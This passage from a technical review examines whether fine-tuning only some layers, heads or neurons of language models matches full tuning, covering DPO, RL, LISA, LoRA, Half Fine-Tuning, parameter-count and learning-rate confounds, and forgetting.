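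The adapter also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.2 to 72.7 per cent, or about 125 fewer problems solved. The researchers call this a slight decrease in reasoning ability. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.6 points. The researchers don't report GSM8K scores for full DPO, so Qwen's drop could come from the preference data rather than from training only one layer.

In a related experiment, Zhu and colleagues used supervised training instead of DPO. They trained the adapter on short maths solutions and attached it to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that normally works through problems at length. This one layer at the start was enough to shorten the average answer on a 500-problem maths test from 3,667 tokens to 440, but accuracy fell from 87.8 to 70.4 per cent.

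### DPO in a block of layers

Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, tested more positions and got a different answer. They put rank-16 LoRA adapters in the attention modules of a block of neighbouring layers, nine of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and eleven of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the block through the network in eight steps, with three training seeds for each. They trained on 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about which answer is more helpful or harmless.

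The main measure is the DPO loss on 300 held-out prompts. An untrained adapter changes no probabilities, so Δ₊ and Δ₋ are both zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.6931. The recovered share is measured from this starting loss. Layers are numbered from 1 here.

| Layers trained | Qwen2.5 7B, loss | Recovered share | Llama 3.1 8B, loss | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block (1–9 or 1–11) | 0.6919 | 0.07 | 0.6699 | 0.60 |
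| Best block (14–22 or 7–17) | 0.6753 | 0.94 | 0.6559 | 0.97 |
| Last block (20–28 or 22–32) | 0.6854 | 0.41 | 0.6817 | 0.30 |
| All layers | 0.6742 | 1 | 0.6546 | 1 |

Tuning a block of one third of the layers recovered nearly all of the improvement from full tuning on both models, and the best block was in or near the middle. Picking the lowest of eight losses slightly overstates the best block's result, but neighbouring blocks were almost as good. Tuning the first block recovered almost none of the improvement on Qwen but more than half on Llama, so the value of early layers seems to depend on the model.

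The middle block also saved some time. Each training step was 17 per cent shorter than with adapters in all layers for Qwen and 18 per cent shorter for Llama, about what the rough count predicts when the backward pass can stop a third of the way from the input. (That count leaves out the extra forward pass DPO needs for the untouched copy of the model.)

### Lower loss without better answers

A lower DPO loss didn't always mean better answers. Chen and colleagues had other models judge the answers to 1,000 prompts. Qwen3-Max, which graded each answer from 1 to 5, found that DPO in the middle third of Qwen2.5 models gained almost as much as DPO in all layers:

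| Model | Gain, middle third | Gain, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.201 | 0.206 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.152 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.429 | 0.428 |

(The gain for all layers on the 7B model is calculated from the other two comparisons.)

On Llama 3.1 8B, two other judges both preferred the model with adapters in all layers. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 6.1 percentage points with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge and by 7.7 points with GPT-5.5. Human judges in a blind comparison also leaned towards the all-layer model on both Llama and Qwen, but the comparison was too small to be conclusive. The three human judges were the researchers, who read Chinese translations of 120 answers per model.

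Chen and colleagues also trained adapters in all layers of Llama and then switched off one third of them at a time. Switching off the middle third raised the DPO loss the most but had no clear effect on the judged quality of the answers. Switching off the first third lowered the judged quality the most, by 0.45 points out of 5. So, at least for Llama, the layers that most affect the loss may not be the ones that most affect judged quality. This could explain part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, who scored only answers. But the adapters were trained together, so switching off one third may have disrupted the others.

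Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of a layer, while Chen and colleagues trained only small adapters in the attention modules. Chen and colleagues also used β = 0.1, which keeps the model close to its starting point. When Zhu and colleagues tried that value on Llama 3.1 8B, their adapter scored only 7.08 on AlpacaEval, compared with 17.66 at β = 0.01. Full DPO in Chen's experiments may therefore have changed the model less, making it easier to reproduce with a few layers.

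Chen and colleagues also don't describe an instruction-tuning step for their starting models. Before DPO, their Qwen model won 52 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons and their Llama model 6 per cent, so the two were probably at very different stages of training. In an exploratory test with another preference dataset, HelpSteer2, DPO in all layers lowered the judge's scores for both models, so there was no gain for tuning a few layers to reproduce.

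### Training a few layers with a reward

Preference tuning can also use reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on human preferences. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to confine RLHF to a few layers. The closest work uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. It therefore measures skill at tasks such as maths, not whether people prefer the answers.

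The most direct result comes from *Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that RL on a single layer can match RL on all weights in Qwen3 and other models trained with verifiable rewards. The middle layers contributed most, and those near the input and output contributed much less. This ranking was similar across datasets, tasks, model families and RL algorithms. The larger contribution of the middle layers fits the results for maths on OLMo2 and the DPO losses of Chen and colleagues, but not the success of DPO on the first layer. Correct answers and preferred answers may depend on different layers, but testing this would require training the same model with each kind of reward.

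Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, froze parts of models that answer questions about images. These models had already gone through supervised training, which usually comes before DPO too. Freezing the middle or last third during RL removed most of the gains, while freezing the first third had a much weaker effect. The last third's importance doesn't contradict the single-layer results, because freezing layers is a different test from training them alone. Visual reasoning may also use the network differently, since early layers in these models handle much of the simple image processing.

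Other researchers have used RL to train steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of a few thousand numbers that the model adds to its running representation after a layer. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that training a vector in every layer could match the maths performance of full RL. This method trains few parameters but still changes the model at every depth. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) then trained a vector at one layer at a time. Most layers improved on the starting model, but none matched vectors in all layers when the model sampled its answers at random. Several did match when the model always chose the most probable next token. The researchers suggest that a single vector moves the model towards correct answers but doesn't make it confident enough, so random sampling still leads to mistakes.

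*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) proposes shaping the output head early in RL training and finds that this speeds up optimization. It does not aim to find a small set of layers that can replace full tuning.

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues also tried RL on their inserted first layer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model for about 770 steps on 32 maths problems and tested it on the same 32. At λ = 1 it solved 15, compared with 12 before training. A gain of three problems on the training set is weak evidence that one layer is enough for RL, and there was no full-RL run to compare with.

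## Is the effect due to the layers' position or to the number of trainable parameters?

Position seems to matter more than the number of trainable parameters, at least for maths, classification and the DPO loss. Sets of layers of the same size often score differently at different depths, and training several times as many parameters often changes little. The evidence on chat quality is thinner. The main studies rarely report a separate learning-rate search for each set of layers, so some of the differences may come from the learning rate instead of the choice of layers.

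The two explanations are hard to separate because training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters. If training two layers produces a good assistant, their position may matter, or 400 million trainable weights may be enough in any layers. Comparisons between LISA and LoRA are even harder to interpret, because LISA makes full-rank changes to a few layers at a time, while LoRA makes low-rank changes to every layer.

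### Counting the parameters of Llama 2 7B

A LoRA adapter of rank r on a matrix with m rows and n columns has r(m + n) parameters. The table gives these counts for Llama 2 7B, whose feed-forward network is 11,008 numbers wide and whose vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

| Part of the model | Matrices | Weights | LoRA parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 of 4,096 × 4,096 | 67.1 million | 32,768 |
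| Feed-forward network, one layer | 3 of 4,096 × 11,008 | 135.3 million | 45,312 |
| One layer | 7 | 202.4 million | 78,080 |
| All 32 layers | 224 | 6,476 million | 2,498,560 |
| Embedding table and output head | 2 of 32,000 × 4,096 | 262.1 million | – |

LISA's main setting trains the embedding table, the output head and two layers at once, a total of 262 + 2 × 202 = 667 million weights, or 9.9 per cent of the model. Rank-128 LoRA in all seven modules of every layer trains 128 × 2,498,560 = 320 million parameters, or 4.7 per cent.

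One fully trained layer has 202.4 million parameters, about as many as rank-81 LoRA in every layer, which has 2,498,560 parameters per rank. Training only one layer can therefore involve more trainable parameters than an ordinary LoRA run over the whole network. For example, Shi and colleagues used rank 32 in their LoRA run, which comes to 80 million parameters.

Two methods can train the same number of parameters but restrict the model's changes differently. Training all 202 million parameters in one layer allows any change to that layer but leaves the other 31 fixed. Rank-81 adapters with the same number of parameters can adjust every layer, but each matrix can change in only 81 independent directions.

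The number of trainable parameters also depends on whether one counts the weights trained at any moment or over the whole run. LISA trains 667 million weights at a time, but by the end of a typical run it has changed 17 or 18 layers plus the embedding table and output head, which together have 3.7 to 3.9 billion weights, more than half the model. The lower-scoring runs that kept the same two layers throughout trained 667 million weights by either count. Training only the embedding table and output head scored just as well on MT-Bench as those runs, which trained two and a half times as many weights.

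### What LISA's comparison with LoRA held fixed

Pan and colleagues put their LoRA adapters on "all linear layers", which this report calls linear modules. These include the seven matrices in each layer. The paper doesn't specify whether they also include the output head, also a linear module, but an adapter there would add only 4.6 million parameters to the 320 million.

Pan and colleagues chose the number of layers for LISA so that it used no more memory than LoRA, which left LISA with about twice as many trainable parameters. LoRA at rank 256 would be a closer match in parameters, with 640 million, but its memory use would peak at 26 GB instead of 23. Pan and colleagues tried ranks 128 and 256 and list 128 as the best for every model, so doubling LoRA's parameters apparently didn't help. They give no scores for rank 256, so the size of the difference is unknown.

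The number of parameters LoRA trained on Llama 2 70B is unclear. The main text gives its rank as 256, but the list of settings gives 128, and LoRA ran out of memory at rank 256 in the memory test. The adapters would have about 3.3 billion parameters at rank 256 and 1.7 billion at rank 128, while LISA trains 3.9 billion at any moment. When LISA beat LoRA by 0.62 points on MT-Bench, it may therefore have been training about 1.2 times as many parameters or 2.4 times as many.

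Pan and colleagues suggest that LISA is better at memorization because it trains the full width of each layer it selects, and that depth, which LoRA covers better, matters more for reasoning. Testing this requires separating the effects of layer position and parameter count, which would take two more runs. One would put rank-128 adapters in two layers at a time, about 20 million parameters, to measure how much worse LISA does without full-size matrices. The other would put rank-162 adapters in every layer, for the same total number of parameters as two full layers.

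### What else changes with the choice of layers

The learning rate is the most serious of the other confounds, because the best rate depends on how many weights are trainable. Adam and AdamW move each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. If n weights are trainable, the length of the whole step is therefore about

step length ≈ η√n

The estimated step length, η√N, is 1.29 for LISA on Llama 2 7B (η = 5×10⁻⁵, N = 667 million trained weights) and 0.41 for full tuning (η = 5×10⁻⁶, N = 6.74 billion). LISA's steps were about three times as long as full tuning's, even though it trained a tenth of the weights. At the same learning rate, they would have been about a third as long. Training one layer at full tuning's learning rate gives steps about a sixth as long, so a poor result might only mean that the layer's weights hardly changed.

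This estimate is too rough to give the best learning rate for a set of layers, so experimenters have to search for it. Pan and colleagues searched for each method, but the best rate for full tuning was the lowest of the five they tried, so an even lower one might have scored better. The learning rate can matter as much as the choice of layers. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, raising the rate tenfold for full DPO more than halved one AlpacaEval score.

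LoRA makes it harder to separate the effect of layer position from that of parameter count, because implementations usually divide the scaling constant by the rank. An experimenter who raises the rank from 8 to 64 to make up for training fewer layers also cuts the adapter's scale to an eighth of its previous value, unless they adjust the constant too.

Position also determines how many later layers a change passes through. In a 32-layer model, a change to layer 1 affects the input of 31 more layers, while a change to layer 32 affects only the output head. No experiment on a single model can separate position from the number of later layers, because one determines the other. Comparing models of different depths would help. If the best layers to tune are always the same fraction of the way through, that would suggest they do a particular kind of work. If they are always the same number of layers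 from the end, the number of later layers may be what matters.

The embedding table and output head can also make it hard to separate the effect of position from that of parameter count. LISA always trains both, BAdam freezes both, and most LoRA runs leave at least the embedding table frozen. In LISA's main setting, they make up 39 per cent of the trainable weights. A run that trains "two middle layers" with LISA's method therefore also trains the first and last matrices in the network.

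### A design that would separate them

LoRA makes matching easy, because the rank can rise as the number of layers falls. In Llama 2 7B, rank 8 in all 32 layers, rank 32 in eight layers, rank 64 in four and rank 256 in one all come to 20.0 million parameters. A full experiment could work like this, with the embedding table and output head frozen throughout:

1. Divide the 32 layers into eight blocks of four and train each block separately at rank 64. The number of parameters stays the same and only the depth changes.
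2. Repeat this at ranks 16 and 256, which give 5 million and 80 million parameters. The depth now stays the same while the number changes.
3. Train five random sets of four layers at each of the three ranks, and all 32 layers at ranks 2, 8 and 32, which have the same three parameter counts.
4. Try four learning rates for each combination and pick the best on held-out examples, not on the benchmark itself.
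5. Train each combination again at its best rate with five new random seeds, and report those scores.

If only the number of parameters matters, the eight blocks should score about the same at each budget, and all of them should improve as the rank rises. If position matters, the same blocks should score highest at every budget. The two could also interact, so that position matters a lot with 5 million parameters and very little with 80 million, because a large enough budget might make up for a block's poor position.

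Five seeds per configuration are worth running because MT-Bench scores are noisy. Pan and colleagues reported ranges of about ±0.15 for some of their scores. If that is the standard deviation between runs, then with three runs per configuration, the difference between two configurations has a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/3) = 0.12, and a real gap of 0.2 could easily be missed. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 0.09.

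The 14 sets of layers and three budgets give 42 combinations. The learning-rate search takes 168 runs and the final training 210, or 378 in total. Luo and colleagues measured 3.2 hours of backward computation for one LoRA epoch of Llama 3 8B on Alpaca-GPT4, so the whole experiment would take at least 1,200 hours on similar hardware. LIMA has about a fiftieth as many examples, so the experiment would take a few dozen hours with it.

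### How the main studies compare with this design

The table grades five studies, including one that the earlier sections did not cover. In it, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, trained a tenth of a model's attention heads, either chosen by a ranking or at random. Attention heads are parallel units within the attention part of a layer, each with its own slice of the weight matrices. (This is a different group from Chen, Dong and Zhang, who tested DPO in blocks of layers.)

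| Study | Same size at different depths? | Random sets of the same size? | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Not tested | Three fixed pairs of layers | One search per method |
| Shi and colleagues | Same number of modules, not of parameters | Only when freezing about a quarter | Taken from the baselines |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes between segments, roughly against all layers | No | No search reported |
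| Zhu and colleagues (DPO) | Yes, but only the first and last layers | No | One rate for all partial runs |
| Chen and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, 79 of 784 heads | One rate for every method |

None of the five studies both varies the depth of the trained layers at a fixed size and searches for the best learning rate for each set of layers. Pan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues repeated training with three seeds, but Shi and colleagues repeated only the grading, and Zhao and colleagues report no repeated training runs for their segments.

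The segment experiments could have matched the parameter count of all-layer LoRA by using rank 40, because a fifth of the layers at rank 40 has as many trainable parameters as all the layers at rank 8.

Shi and colleagues matched the number of frozen modules, but the number of trained parameters can still differ substantially. In Llama 2 7B, an adapter on a feed-forward matrix has 1.8 times as many parameters as one on an attention matrix. Freezing 56 modules removes about 18 per cent of the adapter parameters if the modules are all attention matrices and about 34 per cent if they are all feed-forward matrices. Freezing the first eight layers removes 25 per cent. ILA may freeze more of one kind of module than random selection would, so its lead over random freezing could partly reflect a different number of trained parameters.

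Chen, Dong and Zhang probably came closest to isolating the effect of position, since every block of layers they trained with DPO had the same number of adapter parameters. Parameter count therefore can't explain why training the middle blocks lowered the loss far more than training the last ones. But the judged quality of the answers didn't follow the loss closely, so the result is weaker evidence about which layers to train for a better assistant.

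### Random attention heads

Chen and colleagues control directly for the number of trainable parameters. They trained the whole model for 20 steps on 100 examples, then ranked the attention heads by how much their weight matrices had changed. They compared training only the top tenth with training only a randomly chosen tenth. In Qwen2.5 7B, a tenth is 79 of 784 heads, which by their count hold 0.94 per cent of the model's parameters.

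The table gives their scores on the full training data, averaged over Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B. DialogSum tests how well a model summarizes conversations, and BioInstruct tests how well it follows biomedical instructions. Both scores measure how much the answer overlaps with a reference text.

| Task | Untuned | Random heads | Selected heads | All weights | Recovered share, random | Recovered share, selected |
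|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.89 | 65.63 | 79.55 | 78.36 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| DialogSum | 22.85 | 40.52 | 48.24 | 46.49 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| BioInstruct | 14.07 | 33.75 | 40.87 | 39.25 | 0.78 | 1.06 |

The choice of heads made a large difference even though the number of heads was the same. The GSM8K test set has roughly 700 problems, so each model's score has a sampling error of about ±3 points. The selected heads' one-point lead over full tuning is within that error, but their 14-point lead over random heads is not.

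The ranking is also stable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the ranking with different random examples, any two of the three resulting sets shared about 91 per cent of their heads, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

Training more of the heads didn't help. With a tenth of the GSM8K training data, Qwen2.5 7B scored 82.6 per cent when only the top 10 per cent of heads were trained, 82.1 with 30 per cent, 79.8 with 50 per cent and 81.5 with 70 per cent. Training all weights gave 80.1. Training a random tenth of the heads on the same data gave 72.9, so which heads were trained mattered much more than a sevenfold increase in their number.

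This result is weaker because every method used the same learning rate. The η√n estimate implies that training 0.94 per cent of the weights at the rate used for full tuning gives steps about a tenth as long as full tuning's. The ranking picks the heads that changed most in a short run, so it favours heads that can make progress at such a low rate. Randomly chosen heads might catch up with a higher rate or longer training.

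The experiment doesn't test position directly, because both the random and the selected heads come from many layers. In Chen and colleagues' maps of Qwen3 8B, the most important heads for DialogSum are in intermediate layers, but those for GSM8K are in deeper layers, which doesn't match the advantage of middle layers for maths in the OLMo2 tests. The Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B models in the experiment were already instruction-tuned, so their scores mostly reflect how models learn a narrow task.

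Chen and colleagues compared LoRA at different ranks with the selected heads on Qwen2.5 7B. With a tenth of the data, GSM8K accuracy rose from 71.8 per cent at rank 32 to 75.2 at rank 128, but only to 75.4 at rank 256. They report 78.8 for the selected heads and conclude that the gap comes from structure rather than capacity. But 78.8 is the average for three models in their main results, where the selected heads scored 82.6 on Qwen2.5 7B. Rank-128 LoRA scored 79.5 on this model in the main results, not 75.2, so some other part of the setup must also have changed. Accuracy may still level off as rank increases, but the comparison with the selected heads is unreliable.

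### Random feed-forward neurons

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test on the feed-forward networks. Their method trains the neurons (columns of the feed-forward matrices) whose activation is positive and steady across the training data, with a standard deviation less than a tenth of the mean. They compared this with training randomly chosen neurons. The recovered shares in the table are relative to updating all weights.

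| Model | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, selected | BioInstruct, random | BioInstruct, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 1.06 | 0.15 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 1.05 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 1.02 | 0.22 | 1.06 |

Selected neurons again did far better than random ones. However, the main text doesn't give the size of the random set, and the number of selected neurons varies with the data. If the random set was smaller, some of the gap comes from the difference in the number of trainable parameters.

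Random selection worked better on a different task in each experiment. Random heads recovered 0.78 of the gain on BioInstruct and 0.35 on GSM8K, while random neurons did better on GSM8K than on BioInstruct for all three models. The difference may come from training attention weights in one experiment and feed-forward weights in the other. It may also come from the evaluation, since the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.3 per cent on GSM8K before training in Chen's tests and 42.9 per cent in Wu's. A lower starting score leaves more room for easy gains, such as learning the expected answer format.

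### Random weights and matched modules

Choosing which weights to train at random can work much better with a suitable learning rate. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Xu and Zhang trained randomly chosen individual weights of a pretrained model and froze the rest. This matched LoRA on a variety of tasks with fewer trainable parameters, but it needed a much higher learning rate than usual. They argue that masking makes the loss flatter, which both allows and requires larger training steps.

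Their result suggests that the low scores of random heads and neurons may be partly due to the learning rate. It doesn't show that position is unimportant, though, because a random mask spreads the trainable weights over every layer. Testing position would require putting them all in the first few layers or the last few.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines made a different comparison at matched size, between adapters only in the attention modules and adapters only in the feed-forward modules, and searched for the best learning rate in each setting. In Llama 3.1 8B, rank 256 in attention and rank 128 in the feed-forward network both come to about 220 million parameters, but the attention-only adapters did clearly worse. The best learning rate for LoRA in these experiments was about ten times the best rate for full tuning, the same ratio that Pan and colleagues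 used.

The layer experiments lack this kind of control, but this one varied the type of module, not the depth. Its result also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' success with attention heads, perhaps because they trained on much narrower tasks. Shi and colleagues also found a small MT-Bench advantage for feed-forward over attention modules, but at equal rank their feed-forward adapters had 1.4 times as many parameters, which alone could explain the advantage.

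## Why does tuning fewer layers sometimes beat tuning all of them?

Partial tuning seems to beat full tuning for different reasons on different tests. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the best-supported reason is that it preserves more of the pretrained model's abilities. On chat benchmarks, most leads are so small that a poorly tuned baseline or a noisy judge could produce them. There is little evidence that partial tuning works by preventing overfitting.

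LISA outperformed full tuning on MT-Bench, as did freezing the modules ranked lowest by ILA in that method's experiments, and training only the middle layers of OLMo2 gave higher maths scores. The largest set of relevant experiments comes from a method called Half Fine-Tuning.

### Half Fine-Tuning

*HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains half of a model's weights and freezes the other half. In every layer, it randomly freezes two of the four attention matrices and one of the two normalization modules. The feed-forward network has three matrices, so HFT freezes two of them in half of the layers and one in the rest. It always trains the embedding table and output head. Unlike LISA, it chooses which weights to freeze only once per training stage, so those weights don't change during the stage. Because part of every layer trains, the results concern how much of the network to tune, not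 which layers.

The idea came from a pilot test in which Hui and colleagues took Llama 2 7B Chat, a fully tuned model, and reset half of its matrices to their pretrained values. They measured knowledge by the average score on three sets of factual questions answered from memory (NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and general ability by the average score on six tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and coding. Alignment tuning had cut the knowledge score from 22.9 to 5.7, and the reset raised it to 13.7. Tuning had raised general ability from 34.4 to 37.6, and the reset lowered it to 36.2. The reset therefore undid nearly equal shares of the knowledge loss (47 per cent) and the ability gain (44 per cent), although Hui and colleagues emphasise how much knowledge returned and how little ability the model lost.

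Training only half of the weights from the start worked better. Hui and colleagues instruction-tuned Llama 2 on Tülu 2, a large mixture of instruction datasets, and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback. Both versions of DPO started from the model that had all its weights updated during instruction tuning.

| Model and stage | Ability, start | Full | Half | Knowledge, start | Full | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
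| 7B, instruction tuning | 34.4 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| 13B, instruction tuning | 45.0 | 47.2 | 50.1 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| 7B, DPO | 41.0 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| 13B, DPO | 47.2 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

In instruction tuning, half tuning improved general ability 1.29 times as much as full tuning did on the 7B model, and 2.32 times as much on the 13B model. Full DPO added less than a point, which is too small a gain for a meaningful ratio. Half tuning also took about 31 per cent less time than full tuning on the 7B model.

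The results for chat answers are less favourable to half tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, the 7B model's win rate after instruction tuning was 6.96 per cent with full tuning and 5.59 per cent with half tuning. After DPO, the rates were 10.68 and 9.07 per cent. The 13B model did better with half tuning, by 2.11 points after instruction tuning and 0.13 points after DPO. Measured from the fully instruction-tuned model, half tuning recovered 0.57 of full DPO's gain at 7B and 1.04 at 13B. Half tuning also did better on IFEval with newer models, scoring 67.1 per cent against 61.0 for full tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, and 37.9 against 34.6 on Qwen2.5 7B.

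### Learning eight tasks in a row

Hui and colleagues also tested continual learning, where a model trains on one task after another and may lose earlier skills. They started from Llama 2 Chat and used TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes science questions, code and meeting summaries. Half tuning drew a new half of the weights to train for each task. The table gives the average final score on all eight tasks and the average change in the earlier tasks' scores since the model learned them. GEM and replay are existing methods for reducing forgetting that reuse stored examples.

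| Model and method | Final score, full | Half | Change on earlier tasks, full | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no remedy | 45.7 | 51.3 | −10.2 | −5.6 |
| 7B, GEM | 48.2 | 50.2 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| 7B, replay | 54.3 | 54.1 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| 13B, no remedy | 49.0 | 52.0 | −9.4 | −8.5 |
| 13B, GEM | 50.4 | 53.6 | −8.9 | −6.1 |
| 13B, replay | 54.7 | 57.4 | −0.6 | +1.6 |

Half tuning reduced forgetting in every comparison. On the 7B model, replay removed half tuning's lead in the final score, as one would expect if the lead came from forgetting less. On the 13B model, though, the lead was almost unchanged with replay.

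One variant, closer to layer freezing, trained every second layer in full and froze the others. The 7B model's final score was 47.9, better than the 45.7 from full tuning but well below the 51.3 from training half of every layer. Hui and colleagues suggest that mixing trained and frozen weights within each layer lets them interact more.

### Does partial tuning prevent overfitting?

Regularization is any restriction that limits overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Pan and colleagues attribute LISA's lead to a regularizing effect similar to that of dropout, which switches off a random part of a network's activations at each training step. The resemblance is loose, because LISA keeps every layer active and restricts only which weights change.

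The LISA paper's own experiments offer little support for the idea that tuning fewer layers helps by reducing overfitting. The main runs made a single pass through about 52,000 conversations, which leaves few chances to memorize them. In a test with a tenth of the data held out, the held-out loss followed the same trend as the training loss, whereas overfitting would make the two diverge. LISA with a fixed pair of layers restricts training even more than ordinary LISA, yet it scored below full tuning.

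In the ILA tests, partial tuning helped about as much with a large dataset as with a small one. Freezing a quarter of the modules raised MT-Bench scores by an average of 0.15 points with LIMA's 1,000 examples and 0.13 points with Alpaca-GPT4's 52,000. If overfitting to small instruction sets were the cause of the gain, it should have been clearly larger with LIMA.

Hui and colleagues looked for overfitting directly. They trained two newer models on WizardLM-143K, a set of about 143,000 instructions, and measured each model's average score on seven benchmarks at five points during training.

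| Training step | Llama 3.1 8B, full | Half | Qwen2.5 7B, full | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| 896 | 46.4 | 50.6 | 60.0 | 62.1 |
| 1,344 | 49.1 | 52.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| 1,792 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| 2,234 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 64.0 |

Overfitting doesn't explain half tuning's lead over full tuning in these runs. Half tuning was ahead from the first measurement, and full tuning kept improving for most of the run. Overfitting would also make the lead grow over time, but on Llama it fell from 4.9 points to 2.6, and on Qwen it rose and then fell back. Overfitting can still happen, as BAdam's developers saw when they fully tuned Llama 3 8B at a high learning rate for three passes through the data.

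Hui and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for regularization. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and M a mask that is 1 for trained weights and 0 for frozen ones. They show that the lowest loss half tuning can reach is at least as high as the minimum of

L(θ) + ‖(I − M)(θ − θ₀)‖²

The second term penalizes any movement in the frozen weights. But the result holds for every mask, even a badly chosen one, and it concerns the training loss, so it gives no reason to expect better answers to new questions.

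### Does partial tuning forget less?

The clearest sign of forgetting in the half-tuning experiments is the 13B model's MMLU score. Full instruction tuning lowered it from 52.2 to 50.6, while half tuning raised it to 54.5, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. LoRA shows the same trade-off more strongly. On the 7B model, it kept the knowledge score at 22.2, almost the pretrained value, but achieved only about 55% of full tuning's gain in general ability.

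Hui and colleagues also tested LISA independently. On the 7B model, it scored 41.2 on general ability and 17.2 on knowledge, compared with 41.0 and 14.7 for full tuning. LISA's advantage was almost entirely in knowledge, even though it changes most of the network by the end of a long run.

However, the knowledge score doesn't rise steadily as more weights stay frozen. These are the 7B model's scores after instruction tuning with different shares of the transformer layers' weights in training:

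| Share trained | Knowledge score |
|---|---|
| 39% | 14.8 |
| 50% | 18.1 |
| 61% | 18.0 |
| 100% | 14.7 |
| 50%, with embedding table and output head frozen | 13.7 |

Training 39 per cent of the model preserved no more knowledge than training all of it, and also freezing the embedding table and output head made the knowledge loss worse. If freezing a weight simply protected what it stores, both settings should have preserved more knowledge than ordinary half tuning.

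Part of the explanation may be that the scores depend on how a model answers as well as what it knows. The three knowledge tests mark an answer correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a chatty reply can be marked wrong even if it contains the right fact. On TriviaQA, the untuned 13B model scored 24.0 per cent and the untuned 7B model 40.2 per cent, although the larger model surely knows at least as much.

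Something similar happened in continual learning. After full tuning on science questions, the 7B model's score on an earlier task, classifying central-bank statements, dropped from 46.4 to 0.4. It recovered to 43.1 after the next task, a set of maths questions. The model can't have lost the skill, so it had probably picked up the wrong answer format. With half tuning, the score fell much less at the same point, from 59.1 to 46.0. Half tuning may protect the model's ability to switch between formats as much as its stored knowledge.

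Zhao and colleagues offer perplexity as evidence that training the middle layers of OLMo2 13B reduces forgetting. Perplexity on IFEval was 14.54 after training the middle layers and 14.70 after LoRA in all layers, and the gap on MT-Bench was the same size. These gaps are too small to support their claim that the middle layers are substantially better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the IFEval gap is a difference of ln(14.70/14.54) = 0.011 in loss. LoRA in all layers raised perplexity by only 1.2 per cent, so there was hardly any forgetting to prevent.

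The strategies rank in the same order on both datasets, so the gap may not be pure chance, but Zhao and colleagues report no spread or repeated runs. Prompts from IFEval and MT-Bench also poorly represent what a model learned in pretraining. A closed-book knowledge test before and after tuning would be more convincing.

### Does full tuning overshoot?

Full tuning overshoots if it moves the weights in a useful direction but too far. One can test this without any training, by scaling down the whole difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

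W(λ) = W_base + λ(W_instruct − W_base)

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the instruct model. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this method partial adaptation. The researchers tested nine values of λ on 18 open models with at least 1 billion parameters and measured few-shot performance, where the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question. The score is an average over 21 datasets, including knowledge questions, reading comprehension and financial text. The table lists five of the models, with the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate at the λ that was best for few-shot tasks.

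| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | Best λ | Change in win rate against instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 0.25 | −6.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 0.75 | −4.4 |

All 18 models did best with λ below 1. In 17 of them, a mixture beat both the base and the instruct model, while for Mixtral 8x22B the base model was best. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same tests they report, which inflates the gains a little. The highest of nine scores is partly luck, but luck would not put the best λ below 1 in every model.

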